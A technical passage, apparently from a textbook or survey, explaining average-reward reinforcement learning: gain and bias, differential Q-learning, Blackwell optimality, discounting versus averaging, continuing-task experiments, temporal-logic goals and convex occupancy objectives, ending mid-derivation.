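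If the chain has a single stationary distribution $d_\pi$, the gain is $\sum_s d_\pi(s)\,r_\pi(s)$, where $d_\pi(s)$ is the share of time the agent spends in state $s$ and $r_\pi(s)$ is the expected reward there under the policy. The gain is linear in these shares, so the formula does not fit an objective that is not, such as how close the agent comes to patrolling evenly.

The gain also leaves out how the rewards vary. A policy that earns 1/2 on every step has the same gain as one that earns 0 or 1 with equal probability. Rojas and Lee (2025), in *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, give algorithms that learn the whole long-run distribution of the reward per step, whose mean is the gain. When actions take unequal amounts of time, the sensible quantity is reward per unit of time. Shtossel, Shaham and colleagues (2026), in *A Harmonic Mean Formulation of Average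 Reward Reinforcement Learning in SMDPs*, warn that it is easy to average such rates incorrectly. For example, a car that covers the same distance first at 20 and then at 40 kilometres per hour averages just under 27, not 30.

### Gain and bias

Suppose a room is either warm or cold at each step, and the reward is 1 for a warm step and 0 for a cold one. On its normal setting, the heating keeps a warm room warm with probability 0.9 and warms a cold room with probability 0.5. In the long run, the room is warm 5/6 of the time, so the gain is 5/6 whether the room starts warm or cold.

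A warm start is still better, because a cold room first has to warm up. The bias $h(s)$ measures this advantage. It is the total amount by which the expected rewards from $s$ exceed a steady income at the rate of the gain:

$$h(s)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\big(r(s_t,a_t)-g\big)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\right].$$

(In chains that cycle, the sum needs an extra averaging before it converges.)

Over a long horizon of $T$ steps, the expected total reward from $s$ is therefore about $gT+h(s)$. It is also the first reward plus the expected total over the other $T-1$ steps, which is about $g(T-1)$ plus the average bias of the next state. Setting the two expressions equal gives

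$$h(s)+g=r_\pi(s)+\sum_{s'}p_\pi(s'\mid s)\,h(s').$$

For the warm room, the equation is $h(\text{warm})+\frac56=1+0.9\,h(\text{warm})+0.1\,h(\text{cold})$, so $h(\text{warm})-h(\text{cold})=\frac53$. The equation for the cold room gives the same difference. Starting warm instead of cold adds 5/3 of a warm step in total, however long the room stays in use. The equations still hold if the same constant is added to every $h(s)$, so they determine the bias only up to a constant.

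To find the best policy, let the agent choose the action in each state:

$$h(s)+g=\max_a\Big[r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,h(s')\Big].$$

This is the average-reward optimality equation, and any $g$ that solves it is the highest possible gain. Whatever the agent does, its expected reward at step $t$ is at most $g+h(s_t)$ minus the expected value of $h(s_{t+1})$. Over $T$ steps the bias terms cancel except at the two ends, so the total expected reward is at most $gT$ plus a bounded amount. Dividing by $T$ and letting $T$ grow gives an average of at most $g$. If the agent always takes a maximizing action, each inequality becomes an equality and the average is exactly $g$.

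The bias can be used to work out how much immediate reward an agent should give up to reach a better state. Suppose that in a cold room the agent can also use a boost, which is certain to warm the room by the next step but reduces the current reward. The boost raises the probability of warmth by 0.5, and the bias of the warm state is 5/3 higher than that of the cold state, so the agent should give up a reward of at most 0.5 × 5/3 = 5/6 to use it. If the boost reduces the reward by 0.5, using it in every cold step raises the gain from about 0.833 to about 0.864.

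Jenkinson's revelation uses the same kind of cancelling terms. Here the corrected grade of a step is $r+h(s')-h(s)$, and maximizing the gain becomes the maintenance goal of always taking an action with the highest corrected grade.

### When the start matters

The optimality equation contains one number $g$ for all states, which makes sense only if the best achievable gain is the same from every starting state. A policy is unichain if its Markov chain has a single set of states that it keeps revisiting, plus perhaps some states it eventually leaves for good. The policy's gain is then the same from every starting state. Rojas and Lee explain that researchers usually assume a policy is unichain when they want to evaluate it.

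Researchers looking for the best policy usually assume that the MDP is communicating, meaning that from each state the agent can reach every other state under some policy. A badly chosen policy may still get stuck, but the highest gain is the same from every starting state, because the agent can always travel to where the rewards are and the rewards it collects on the way don't affect the long-run average. A weakly communicating MDP may also contain states that the agent leaves for good under every policy.

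In a multichain MDP, some policies have more than one separate set of recurring states, as in the building with a locked door between its wings. The highest gain can then depend on the starting state, so the agent needs two equations. The first, $g(s)=\max_a\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,g(s')$, selects the actions that preserve the highest gain still achievable. The second is the earlier optimality equation with $g(s)$ in place of $g$, restricted to those actions.

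Separate recurring sets can also make the gain jump when the policy changes slightly. Suppose an agent is in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, and at each step its policy leaves with probability $\varepsilon$ for a state that gives a reward of 0 and has no exit. The gain is 1 if $\varepsilon=0$. If $\varepsilon$ is one in a billion, the gain is 0, although the agent receives 1 per step for a billion steps on average before this irreversible failure. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) notes that the average reward is in general not a continuous function of the policy, so methods that improve a policy by small adjustments can work poorly. It also notes that checking whether every policy of an MDP is unichain is NP-hard (no known algorithm is fast on all large cases), even when the MDP is fully known.

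### Learning from experience

If the agent knows the MDP, linear programming efficiently finds a policy with the highest gain. Otherwise the agent has to learn from the rewards it receives. Anton Schwartz's R-learning (1993) was the first reinforcement learning algorithm for average reward. Differential Q-learning, which Yi Wan, Abhishek Naik and Richard Sutton published in 2021, is a closely related algorithm with a proof of convergence.

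The agent keeps a table $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the bias of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting optimally afterwards, and a number $\bar r$, which estimates the highest gain. After each step from $s$ to $s'$ with reward $r$, it makes three calculations:

1. It computes the error $\delta=r-\bar r+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$.
2. It adds $\alpha\delta$ to $Q(s,a)$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size.
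3. It adds $\eta\alpha\delta$ to $\bar r$, where $\eta$ is a positive constant.

In the heated room, with $\alpha=0.1$, $\eta=1$ and every estimate starting at 0, a warm step after which the room stays warm has an error of 1, so $Q(\text{warm})$ and $\bar r$ both rise to 0.1. A second such step has an error of $1-0.1+0.1-0.1=0.9$ and raises both to 0.19. If the room turns cold after the third warm step, the error is $1-0.19+0-0.19=0.62$, and both estimates reach 0.252. If the room then stays cold under normal heating, the error is $-0.252$, which lowers the value of normal heating in a cold room to about $-0.025$ and $\bar r$ to about 0.227. The estimates stop drifting when the errors average zero for every state and action, which is the optimality equation.

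With these settings $\bar r$ always equals the sum of the table, because each step adds the same amount to both. This equality fixes the constant that the optimality equation does not determine. According to Shtossel and colleagues, R-learning differs mainly in that it updates its estimate of the gain only after steps on which the agent took the action it currently rates highest.

According to Kazemi and colleagues, the proof for differential Q-learning assumes that the MDP is communicating, that the optimality equation has only one solution up to a constant, and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The agent must also keep updating every state-action pair forever, and the ratio of update frequencies between any two pairs must not become infinite.

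### A reward that can always wait

An agent starts in state A and has two actions. "Wait" keeps it in A, and "go" moves it permanently to state B. Both actions give a reward of 0, and every step in B gives a reward of 1. If the agent waits $n$ steps and then goes, its total reward over $T$ steps is $T-n-1$, so its gain (long-run average reward per step) is 1 for every $n$, even a million.

At any moment, then, waiting one more step before leaving A still achieves the highest possible gain. An agent that reasons this way at every step never leaves A and has a gain of 0. Maximizing gain rules out waiting forever but not any finite delay, so an agent built to collect the reward could stay idle for years and still have an optimal plan by this criterion.

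The bias distinguishes between policies with the same gain. If $h(B)=0$, going immediately from A gives $h(A)=-1$, and each step of waiting lowers the bias at A by 1. In the optimality equation at A, going contributes $h(B)=0$ and waiting contributes $h(A)=-1$, so the agent should go immediately. A policy is bias optimal if it has the highest bias among the policies with the highest gain.

Discounting also breaks the tie. A discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives a reward $t$ steps ahead the weight $\gamma^t$. Waiting $n$ steps and then going is worth $\gamma^{n+1}/(1-\gamma)$, which is largest at $n=0$ for every positive $\gamma$. In 1962 David Blackwell defined a criterion that uses discounting without fixing $\gamma$. A policy is Blackwell optimal if it has the highest discounted value from every state for all $\gamma$ sufficiently close to 1.

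If a policy has the same gain from every start, its discounted value is

$$v_\gamma(s)=\frac{g}{1-\gamma}+h(s)+\text{terms that vanish as }\gamma\to1.$$

Near $\gamma=1$, discounting ranks policies by gain, breaking ties by bias and then by the remaining terms. *Comparing discounted and average-cost Markov Decision Processes* (2021) places these criteria on one scale, with gain optimality at $-1$, bias optimality at 0 and Blackwell optimality at infinity. Bias is not always enough to break a tie. Suppose one action always gives a reward of 0, and another gives 1 now, $-1$ on the next step and 0 after that. Both have a gain and bias of 0, but the second has a discounted value of $1-\gamma$, which is positive, so only the second is Blackwell optimal.

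Blackwell proved that every finite MDP has a Blackwell-optimal policy. In the version of the proof that Grand-Clément and Petrik outline, the discounted value of a policy from a given state is a ratio of two polynomials in the discount factor $\gamma$. Two such functions either coincide or cross finitely many times. Because there are finitely many states and deterministic policies, there is a last crossing, after which the ranking of policies never changes. By the same reasoning, the range of discount factors splits into finitely many segments, each with its own optimal policy, as *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) also notes.

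### Discounting against averaging

Most reinforcement learning uses a fixed discount factor, often 0.99. This keeps an endless sum of rewards finite and helps the algorithms converge. Naik, Shariff and colleagues argue in *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) that discounting is a mistake for continuing tasks (those with no natural end), such as routing internet packets or controlling the temperature of a data centre.

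Their argument starts from the definition of an optimal discounted policy, which must have the highest discounted value in every state. Such a policy exists if the agent can store a separate action for every state. Most practical agents can't, and must choose from a limited family of policies, such as those that a particular neural network can represent. Suppose an agent can't tell two rooms apart, so it has to turn the same way in both, but a left turn is rewarded in the first room and a right turn in the second. Each of its two policies is better in only one room, so neither is optimal.

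To rank policies, the agent needs a single number for each one, such as a weighted average of its state values. One option is to weight the states by how likely the agent is to start in them. Naik and colleagues object that this gives too much importance to the beginning of a long life and to states the agent may never see again. The other natural option is to weight the states by $d_\pi$, the fraction of time the policy spends in each state. If the first state has the distribution $d_\pi$, so does every later state, and the expected reward at each step is $g$. The weighted value is therefore $g(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=g/(1-\gamma)$, so every discount factor gives the same ranking as the gain.

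Discounted algorithms do not always maximize the gain. The common ones choose the action with the highest estimated discounted value in each state, and this choice depends on $\gamma$. Naik and colleagues give an example with one decision, between a reward of 1 immediately and a reward of 2 after five steps. If both routes take five steps to return to the decision, and the larger reward comes on the fifth, the average rewards are 0.2 and 0.4 per step. A discounted agent compares 1 with $2\gamma^4$, so it keeps taking the smaller reward if $\gamma$ is below about 0.84.

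The paper's title overstates this conclusion. The discounted value from a fixed starting distribution is a well-defined objective, and it would suit someone who cares mainly about the first few hundred steps. The argument does show that it poorly describes a goal such as keeping a data centre cool, where those early steps have no special importance.

Defenders of discounting can reply that a discount factor close enough to 1 gives the highest gain anyway. Grand-Clément and Petrik prove that every finite MDP has a Blackwell discount factor, above which every discounted-optimal policy is also Blackwell optimal and so has the highest gain. Blackwell's definition guarantees this for only some discounted-optimal policies. They also calculate an upper bound on the factor from the MDP's rewards and probabilities, without assuming that the MDP is unichain or communicating. A standard algorithm for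 discounted problems can use that bound to find a policy with the highest gain.

Naik and colleagues had already accepted that such a threshold exists, but they objected that it depends on dynamics the agent doesn't know and that most algorithms become unstable as $\gamma$ approaches 1. No single discount factor is large enough for every MDP. In the example above, if each route takes 1,000 steps instead of five, $\gamma$ has to exceed 0.9993 before the agent prefers the larger reward.

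A discount factor can also be too close to 1. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning* (2021) points out that at very high factors, limited numerical precision makes the computation in effect maximize only the gain or the bias. In the waiting example, going now beats waiting one step by about 1, while the total value is about $1/(1-\gamma)$. If $\gamma$ is one billionth below 1, the difference is about one billionth of the total value. Standard 32-bit arithmetic rounds this away, so the two choices tie again, as they did without discounting.

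### Experiments on continuing tasks

Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, tested five standard algorithms that use neural networks (DDPG, TD3, SAC, PPO and DQN). They built 15 tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo, where the agent moves a simulated body, and six from Atari video games. In five of the MuJoCo tasks, the simulator never returned the body to a starting position. In another five, it did so after certain failures, such as a fall, and in the last five, the agent decided when to reset. Each algorithm ran ten times per task, for 3 million steps in MuJoCo and 5 million in Atari.

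The algorithms did much worse without resets. When Wan and colleagues added rare random resets to Swimmer, a task in which a snake-like body has to swim forward, SAC's margin over a random policy grew by 1,384%, TD3's by 465% and DDPG's by 370%. A major cause of the poor performance without resets was an angle that the simulator does not wrap after a full turn. In one run it drifted from 0 to about $-50$ radians, so the agent kept reaching states it had never seen. A number that drifts like this has no long-run distribution, for the same reason that the rule "add 1" on the number line has no invariant probability measure. Recording the angle as a position on a circle, without changing the physics, improved the same three algorithms by 347% to 1,608%.

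Agents trained on the continuing version of a task also behaved differently from agents trained to maximize reward up to the first reset. In the Humanoid task, SAC earned 8.01 per step after continuing training and 6.16 after episodic training. But the first agent was reset 163.5 times per 10,000 steps, and the second only 1.4 times. Each reset carried a 10-point penalty, which the reward from faster movement more than made up for. Any goal defined as an average allows temporary failures like these if reward at other times offsets them.

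The resets may not have been necessary, however. In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues compared reset costs of 1 and 100. With the higher cost, SAC's resets in Humanoid fell from 215.3 to 2.2, while its reward rate, excluding the reset cost, barely changed (7.64 against 7.61). The agent with the lower cost had apparently failed to find a policy that was just as fast and much steadier.

Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.999 brings the discounted objective closer to the gain, but it usually made performance worse. In Humanoid with predefined resets, the four algorithms lost between 42% and 75% of their margin over a random policy. Swimmer was an exception, where TD3 and SAC both improved by about 700%. Adding 100 to every reward ruined performance for almost every combination of task and algorithm, even though it raises every policy's gain by 100 and so leaves their ranking unchanged.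 With a discount factor of 0.99, it also adds 10,000 to the value of every state. Errors in the network's estimates of such large values can hide the small differences between states that the agent needs to choose actions.

One remedy is reward centering, which subtracts an estimate of the gain from every reward but keeps the discount factor. It removed the sensitivity to added constants. Across the 15 MuJoCo tasks, it improved DDPG by 51% on average, TD3 by 22%, SAC by 158% and PPO by 9%, though SAC's average improvement drops to about 7% without the Swimmer task. Performance still declined at high discount factors, but less sharply. These results confirm Naik and colleagues' warning about instability and show that an algorithm can benefit from estimating the gain while still discounting.

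Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2025), in *Average-Reward Soft Actor-Critic*, removed the discount factor from SAC altogether. Their agent maximizes a long-run rate, the average of

$$r(s_t,a_t)-\frac1\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is a default policy and $\beta$ sets how much the agent pays for departing from it. The optimal policy is therefore random to some degree, which Adamczyk and colleagues expect to make it more robust. To fix the arbitrary constant, they subtract the value of one reference state and action from all the others.

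They compared the algorithm with three earlier average-reward methods on six MuJoCo movement tasks, with 20 random seeds for each curve. It learned fastest and reached the best final performance, while the earlier methods failed to meaningfully solve Walker, Ant and Humanoid. It also beat ordinary SAC on the tasks where they compared the two. On Swimmer, ordinary SAC did poorly at the usual discount factor of 0.99 and solved the task only after careful tuning, which is consistent with Wan and colleagues' results on that task.

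The evidence for long-run performance is limited because these comparisons measure the average return over 10 evaluation episodes. Episodes end, so this return is only a proxy for the gain. The method also relies on resets, with a penalty that adapts to the size of recent rewards, and Adamczyk and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to define the best penalty.

### Always, infinitely often and eventually always

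It may be hard to choose a reward function for goals such as keeping a room warm or visiting a corridor regularly, but temporal logic can express them directly. The strict maintenance goal is "always φ", where φ is the desired condition. "Eventually always φ" requires φ only from some point on, so the heated room can start cold. "Infinitely often φ" requires that after every step there is a later one at which φ holds. The reactive maintenance goal of van Riemsdijk and colleagues, to restore φ whenever it fails, is logically equivalent to "infinitely often φ".

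A room that is warm for one minute a year therefore satisfies the goal "warm infinitely often", and such a goal can be met even if the visits become ever rarer. Suppose a guard checks a vault at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, doubling each time. The visits never stop, so he meets the goal "check the vault infinitely often". But he makes only 20 visits in the first million steps, and his long-run share of time at the vault is zero.

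The converse does hold, since a guard who spends any positive share of his time at the vault is there infinitely often. "Eventually always φ" implies a share of 1, but not the reverse. A guard who stays at the vault except at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a share of 1, yet he leaves infinitely often.

Under Baral and colleagues' weaker notion of maintenance, a goal is $k$-maintainable if the agent can restore it within $k$ steps whenever the environment doesn't interfere for that long. If $k=3$ for keeping a room warm and someone opens the door every four steps, this guarantees warmth on only one step in four. If someone opens the door every two steps, it guarantees nothing. This seems a fair way to judge the heating, which can't stop people from opening doors, but the occupants can't learn from it how often they will be warm.

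### Which goals an average can express

No finite opening stretch of behaviour can change a long-run average, so average reward can exactly express only prefix-independent goals. For these goals, a successful sequence stays successful when any finite beginning is added to it, and also when any finite beginning is cut off. Kazemi and colleagues call goals that meet the first condition absolute liveness specifications, and goals that meet the second stable.

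"Always φ" is stable but not an absolute liveness goal, because adding a single step at the start where φ fails makes it false. "Eventually φ" is an absolute liveness goal but not stable, because cutting off the beginning may remove the only step where φ held. "Infinitely often φ" and "eventually always φ" have both properties, and Kazemi and colleagues use the term fairness only for such goals.

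They show how to turn any omega-regular absolute liveness goal into a reward. Omega-regular goals are those that a finite automaton can check while reading an endless sequence of events. Some of the automaton's transitions count as accepting, and a sequence meets the goal if accepting transitions occur infinitely often. The agent runs the automaton alongside the MDP, so that the combined state includes both the MDP's state and the automaton's, and it receives a reward of 1 for each accepting transition.

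This alone isn't enough, because the combined process may not be communicating even if the original MDP is. For example, if the goal is "eventually always in room A, or eventually always out of it", the automaton has to commit to one option and can't return to the other, so an agent that commits wrongly can't learn from its mistake in a single run. Kazemi and colleagues add an action that resets the automaton's memory, with a penalty for using it. The reset changes only this memory, so nobody has to move the agent back to its starting position. Resetting is valid because what happened before the last reset doesn't affect whether an absolute liveness goal is met.

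If the penalty for resetting is large enough, every policy that keeps resetting has a negative average reward, while a policy that resets only finitely often has an average reward of at least zero. The best policies therefore eventually stop resetting. Kazemi and colleagues prove that a policy with the highest average reward then has the highest probability of meeting the goal, and that differential Q-learning finds such a policy.

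The theorem covers only policies that base each action on the current combined state. An agent with unlimited memory whose goal is to eventually stay in room A forever could stay for one step, leave, return for two steps, leave, return for three, and so on, resetting at each departure. It would earn the same average reward as an agent that never leaves, but it would fail the goal.

The doubling guard fails in the opposite way. He meets his goal, but his accepting transitions become so rare that his average reward is zero. An agent with finite memory in a finite MDP can't do this, because anything it does infinitely often has a positive long-run frequency. The equivalence between a recurring goal and a positive average therefore depends on the agent having finite memory.

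The difference matters when the agent also has something else to do. In one of Kazemi and colleagues' examples, the agent must visit a state $a$ infinitely often, but it earns 1 per step only while it stays elsewhere. An agent that earns for $k$ steps between visits averages $k/(k+2)$, so it needs $k=198$ to average 0.99. A larger $k$ always gives a higher average, so, as in the waiting example, no finite delay is best, and an agent that postpones the visit forever breaks the requirement. An agent with unlimited memory can achieve the full average of 1 and still visit $a$ infinitely often by making the gaps between visits grow without limit.

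For agents with finite memory, Kazemi and colleagues use random inspections. At each step, an inspection occurs with a small probability, and the agent's rewards then drop until it produces an accepting transition. Making inspections rare enough brings the average arbitrarily close to the optimum.

Experiments compared the basic method with two earlier translations that use discounted reward on ten small problems, the largest with 2,592 states (15,426 when combined with the automaton). Each method was trained on each problem with 200 sampled settings of the learning parameters, for 10 million steps per setting and without resetting the environment. On many problems, no setting of the earlier methods produced a policy that met the goal. On every problem, at least one setting of the basic method produced a policy that met it with probability 1.

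The results were mixed, with settings tuned by hand and environment resets used only for the earlier methods. On a small frozen-lake problem, the new method took 0.99 seconds, while the earlier methods took 20.23 and 9.88. On a problem called doublegrid, it took 16.43 seconds, while they took 3.45 and 3.09. In seven problems with a second objective, the new method always met the recurring goal with probability 1. It earned an average of 0.999 out of a possible 1 in the first and came within 0.1 of an optimum of 0 in the others. All of these problems are small enough for a table of values, so the experiments don't show how the method would work with neural networks.

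Translating a recurring goal into an average reward usually makes it more demanding. For example, the uncontrolled patrol robot already meets the goal "visit rooms A, B and C infinitely often" with probability one. An automaton for this goal can check for A, then B, then C, and accept each completed round. The uncontrolled robot takes 21.25 steps per round on average, whereas the best policy under the reward walks A, B, C repeatedly, which takes three steps per round and happens to give each room a third of the time.

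The robot no longer divides its time equally among the rooms if the door from B to C jams on half of all attempts and leaves it in B. The fastest round then takes four steps on average, and the robot has the highest possible gain while spending half of its time in B and a quarter in each of the other rooms.

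## Goals stated as a distribution over states

The patrol robot with the jammed door had the highest possible gain while spending half its time in room B. It was rewarded for completed rounds, but its task was to divide its time equally. A designer could look for a better reward, or drop the reward and state the goal as the desired division of time. The goal is then a distribution over states, and the agent succeeds to the extent that its long-run distribution is close to it.

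### Occupancy measures and flow constraints

The occupancy measure of a policy gives the long-run share of time the policy spends on each state-action pair. In the patrol, the state is the robot's current room, and the action is the room it picks for the next step, which may be the same one. So $d(\text{A},\text{B})$ is the share of steps on which the robot is in A and picks B. Adding up the shares of the three actions in A gives $d(\text{A})$, the share of time in A.

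The robot can't choose these numbers freely, because it can only be in a room as often as it arrives there. Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, write the restrictions as conditions on $d$:

$$d(s,a)\ge 0,\qquad \sum_{s,a}d(s,a)=1,\qquad \sum_a d(s',a)=\sum_{s,a}p(s'\mid s,a)\,d(s,a)\ \text{ for every } s'.$$

The last condition, the flow constraint, sets the share of time in $s'$ (left side) equal to the rate at which the agent arrives in $s'$ (right side). This is the same as requiring $d$ to be an invariant measure of the Markov chain that the policy creates. All the conditions are linear, so the permitted occupancies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and finitely many corners. Dividing $d(s,a)$ by $d(s)$ gives the probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$, so an occupancy determines a policy in every state where $d(s) > 0$.

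Flow constraints can rule out a target. Suppose the rooms lie in a row, with B in the middle, and the robot has to move at every step. Every step out of A or C leads into B, and B has no other entrances, so $d(\text{B})=d(\text{A})+d(\text{C})$. The robot therefore spends half its time in B under every policy, so it cannot spend a third of its time in each room.

With the jammed door, the robot can spend a third of its time in each room. It needs two steps on average to get from B to C. If it waits one step in A and one in C each round, a round takes six steps on average, two in each room. The occupancy is 1/3 for trying the door from B, and 1/6 each for waiting in A, going from A to B, waiting in C and going from C to A. The flow constraint holds at C because the arrivals, 1/6 through the door (half of 1/3) plus 1/6 from waiting, add up to C's occupancy of 1/3.

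A policy computed from a point of the polytope may not reproduce that point's occupancy in a single run. Suppose the robot can sit still, and set the occupancy of "stay" to 1/3 in each room. This satisfies every condition, but dividing gives the policy "stay wherever you are", and a robot that follows it from A spends all its time in A. The equal thirds are an average over the three possible starts. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem by assuming that every policy has exactly one long-run distribution, which excludes robots that can sit still. Another solution is to have the robot leave for the next room with probability 1/1,000 at each step. Its long-run shares are then equal thirds from any start, and its occupancy is almost the same as before. In general, if an agent can get from every state to every other, some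 policy comes as close as we like to any point of the polytope within a single run.

### What a reward can and cannot single out

Under an ordinary reward, the gain of a policy is $\sum_{s,a} r(s,a)\,d(s,a)$, which is a linear function of the occupancy. A linear function on a polytope always reaches its maximum at a corner, though it may also reach it at other points. When the patrolling robot can move from any room to any other, its polytope has eight corners. In three of them the robot stays in one room, in three it alternates between two rooms, and in the other two it circles all three rooms, either clockwise (A, B, C) or anticlockwise.

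A reward that depends only on the room cannot make the patrol the only best behavior, for the same reason that assigning utilities to the rooms could not. Dividing time equally among the three rooms yields the average of their rewards, which equals the largest reward only if all three are the same. In that case, staying in A forever is just as good.

A reward on actions works better. If the robot gets 1 for going from A to B, from B to C and from C to A, and 0 for everything else, the clockwise round earns 1 per step and every other occupancy earns less. The robot then divides its time equally among the three states, as a by-product of walking clockwise.

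A reward on actions cannot make the random patrol the only optimum. The random patrol picks each room with probability 1/3 at every step, so each of its nine state-action pairs has an occupancy of 1/9. A mixture of five other policies has the same occupancies: the clockwise and anticlockwise rounds with weight 1/3 each, and sitting in A, in B and in C with weight 1/9 each. For example, the move from A to B makes up a third of the clockwise round, which contributes $\frac13\cdot\frac13=\frac19$, and the other four policies never make that move.

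Because the gain is linear, the random patrol's gain is the average of the other five gains, with the same weights. If the random patrol is optimal, none of the five can have a higher gain, so all five gains must equal the random patrol's, and sitting in A is optimal too. The same argument shows that every other policy is optimal under such a reward, because the random patrol gives positive weight to every pair and so can be written as a mixture that includes any given policy.

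Zahavy and colleagues prove that for some MDPs and some goals about occupancy, there is no fixed reward on states and actions whose optimal occupancies are exactly the ones that meet the goal. This is because every reward has an optimal deterministic policy, but no deterministic policy is optimal for some goals, such as spreading visits across states as evenly as possible.

The result depends on what we allow as a reward. The average-reward version of soft actor-critic subtracts a penalty that grows with the difference between the agent's action probabilities and those of a default policy. If the task reward is zero and the default is to pick each room with probability 1/3, the random patrol incurs no penalty. Any other policy that keeps moving between all three rooms incurs some, so the random patrol scores higher. But a reward that includes this penalty depends on how likely the agent was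 to act as it did, which makes the objective nonlinear in the occupancy. A designer could also let the reward depend on a count of past visits and reward the robot for entering the room it has visited least.

### Convex objectives

Zahavy and colleagues define a convex MDP as the problem of minimizing a convex function $f(d)$ over the permitted occupancies $d$. A function is convex if its value at a mixture of two occupancies is never higher than the same mixture of its values at those two occupancies. Maximizing ordinary reward is the special case $f(d)=-\sum r\,d$, and several goals that researchers had treated separately are also special cases.

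An agent without a task can explore by trying to maximize the entropy of its occupancy, $-\sum d\log_2 d$, which is high when it spreads its time evenly. The uncontrolled patrol robot's distribution over rooms has an entropy of 0.92 bits, while equal time in all three rooms gives the maximum of 1.58 bits. Every patrol that spends equal time in each room maximizes the entropy over rooms, but only the random patrol maximizes the entropy over the nine pairs of room and action. No reward can make the random patrol the only optimum.

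Imitation, which reinforcement learning researchers call apprenticeship learning, is another such goal. An expert demonstrates a task, the designer estimates the expert's occupancy $d_E$, and the agent minimizes the distance $\lVert d-d_E\rVert$. The designer doesn't have to work out what the expert was rewarded for.

A goal can also be a target distribution $d^*$ that no expert has demonstrated. A common measure of how far the actual distribution $d$ is from $d^*$ is the KL divergence, $\sum_s d(s)\log_2\frac{d(s)}{d^*(s)}$, which is zero only if the two are the same. For the uncontrolled robot, the divergence from equal thirds is 0.66 bits. Zahavy and colleagues allow convex constraints on the occupancy, so their formulation also covers goals with limits, such as the lower and upper bounds on shares of time in steady-state planning.

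To solve these problems with standard algorithms, they turn the objective into a game. A (continuous) convex function is the upper envelope of flat planes that touch it from below. In symbols,

$$f(d)=\max_\lambda\Big(\sum_{s,a}\lambda(s,a)\,d(s,a)-f^*(\lambda)\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ is the slope of a plane and $f^*(\lambda)$ is the constant that lowers the plane until it just touches $f$. Minimizing $f$ becomes a game between two players. The agent chooses $d$ to make the expression small, and an imaginary opponent chooses $\lambda$ to make it large. Once $\lambda$ is fixed, the expression is linear in $d$, so the agent faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward $-\lambda(s,a)$.

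A simple rule for the opponent is to use the gradient of $f$ at the agent's average occupancy so far. The agent's reward is then the negative of that gradient, and it changes as the average changes. For the patrol, take $f(d)=\frac12\sum_s\big(d(s)-\frac13\big)^2$. The reward for each room is $\frac13-d(s)$, its shortfall from an equal share. Suppose the robot's first-round policy is to sit in A.

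1. The average occupancy is $(1,0,0)$, so the rewards are $-\frac23$ in A and $\frac13$ in B and C. Sitting in B is a best policy.
2. The average of the two policies is $(\frac12,\frac12,0)$, and the rewards are $-\frac16$, $-\frac16$ and $\frac13$. The best policy is to sit in C.
3. The average of the three policies is $(\frac13,\frac13,\frac13)$, which is the target.

Zahavy and colleagues prove that the average occupancy converges to the optimum, with an error that shrinks like $1/\sqrt K$ after $K$ rounds for the algorithms they analyse. The individual policies need not converge, and in the example none of them patrols. If the robot picks one of the three at random and follows it forever, it stays in one room. To spend equal time in each room in a single run, it has to keep switching between the three policies or use a policy like the one that occasionally changes rooms.

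At the target, every room has a shortfall of zero, so every room gives the same reward. This is the uninformative reward from the proof above. The robot returns to the target because the reward changes whenever the shares drift. If a designer ran the algorithm to the end, saved the final reward and trained a new robot on it, the new robot would not learn to patrol.

The agent also has to estimate its own occupancy from samples, which Zahavy and colleagues name as the main practical difficulty. Counting visits works for three rooms but not for a robot whose state includes a camera image, because the robot will hardly ever see exactly the same image twice. Zahavy and colleagues present their experiments, which use a basic agent without tuning on simple grid worlds, only as a proof of concept.

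*Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) handles richer states by comparing policies on long-run averages of a few features, such as the positions and speeds of a simulated body's joints. Its algorithm trains a set of policies, requires each to achieve at least a fixed fraction of the best possible reward, and gives each a bonus for differing from the most similar policy in the set. When the reward was for standing, the simulated walker learned to stand on both legs, stand on either one, spread its legs and stamp, all with high reward. A reward that seems to specify one behaviour can therefore be compatible with many different long-run distributions.

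A related method gives a guarantee for a single run. Misra, Wisniewski and Bujorianu (2026), in *An Online Multi-Objective Policy Gradient for Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, start from a theorem that David Blackwell proved in 1956. The agent receives several rewards and tries to bring their long-run averages into a convex target set, whatever an adversary does. At each stage it finds the point in the set nearest to the current averages and weights the rewards by the direction from the averages to that point. If the patrol robot has one reward per room, equal to 1 whenever it is there, the averages are the shares of time it spends in each room. With equal thirds as the target, the rule weights each room's reward in proportion to the room's shortfall, as in the game.

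Misra and colleagues extend this from finite to continuous states and test it on a heating, ventilation and humidity problem in which the weather and the occupants are the adversary. They prove that the running average's distance from the target set is eventually no larger than the amount by which the learned policies fall short of Blackwell's condition. They assume that, under every policy in the class, the state keeps drifting back towards some fixed region. A target set is therefore a region the agent can enter, but it is made up of running averages, and the agent has to keep acting to stay inside it.

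### Holding a distribution against noise

In the patrol, the flow constraints determine which distributions are possible, and all of these take the same effort to maintain. In a system with continuous states and constant noise, a narrower distribution usually takes more effort.

Let $x$ be the difference between a room's temperature and 20 degrees, and suppose it follows

$$dx=u\,dt+\sigma\,dW,$$

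where $u$ is the rate at which the heating and cooling change the temperature and $\sigma\,dW$ is random buffeting from doors, weather and people. Without control, the variance of $x$ grows by $\sigma^2$ per unit of time forever, so there is no steady distribution. Now let the controller push back in proportion to the error, $u=-kx$. The push shrinks the variance $V$ at the rate $2kV$ while the noise adds $\sigma^2$. In the steady state the two balance:

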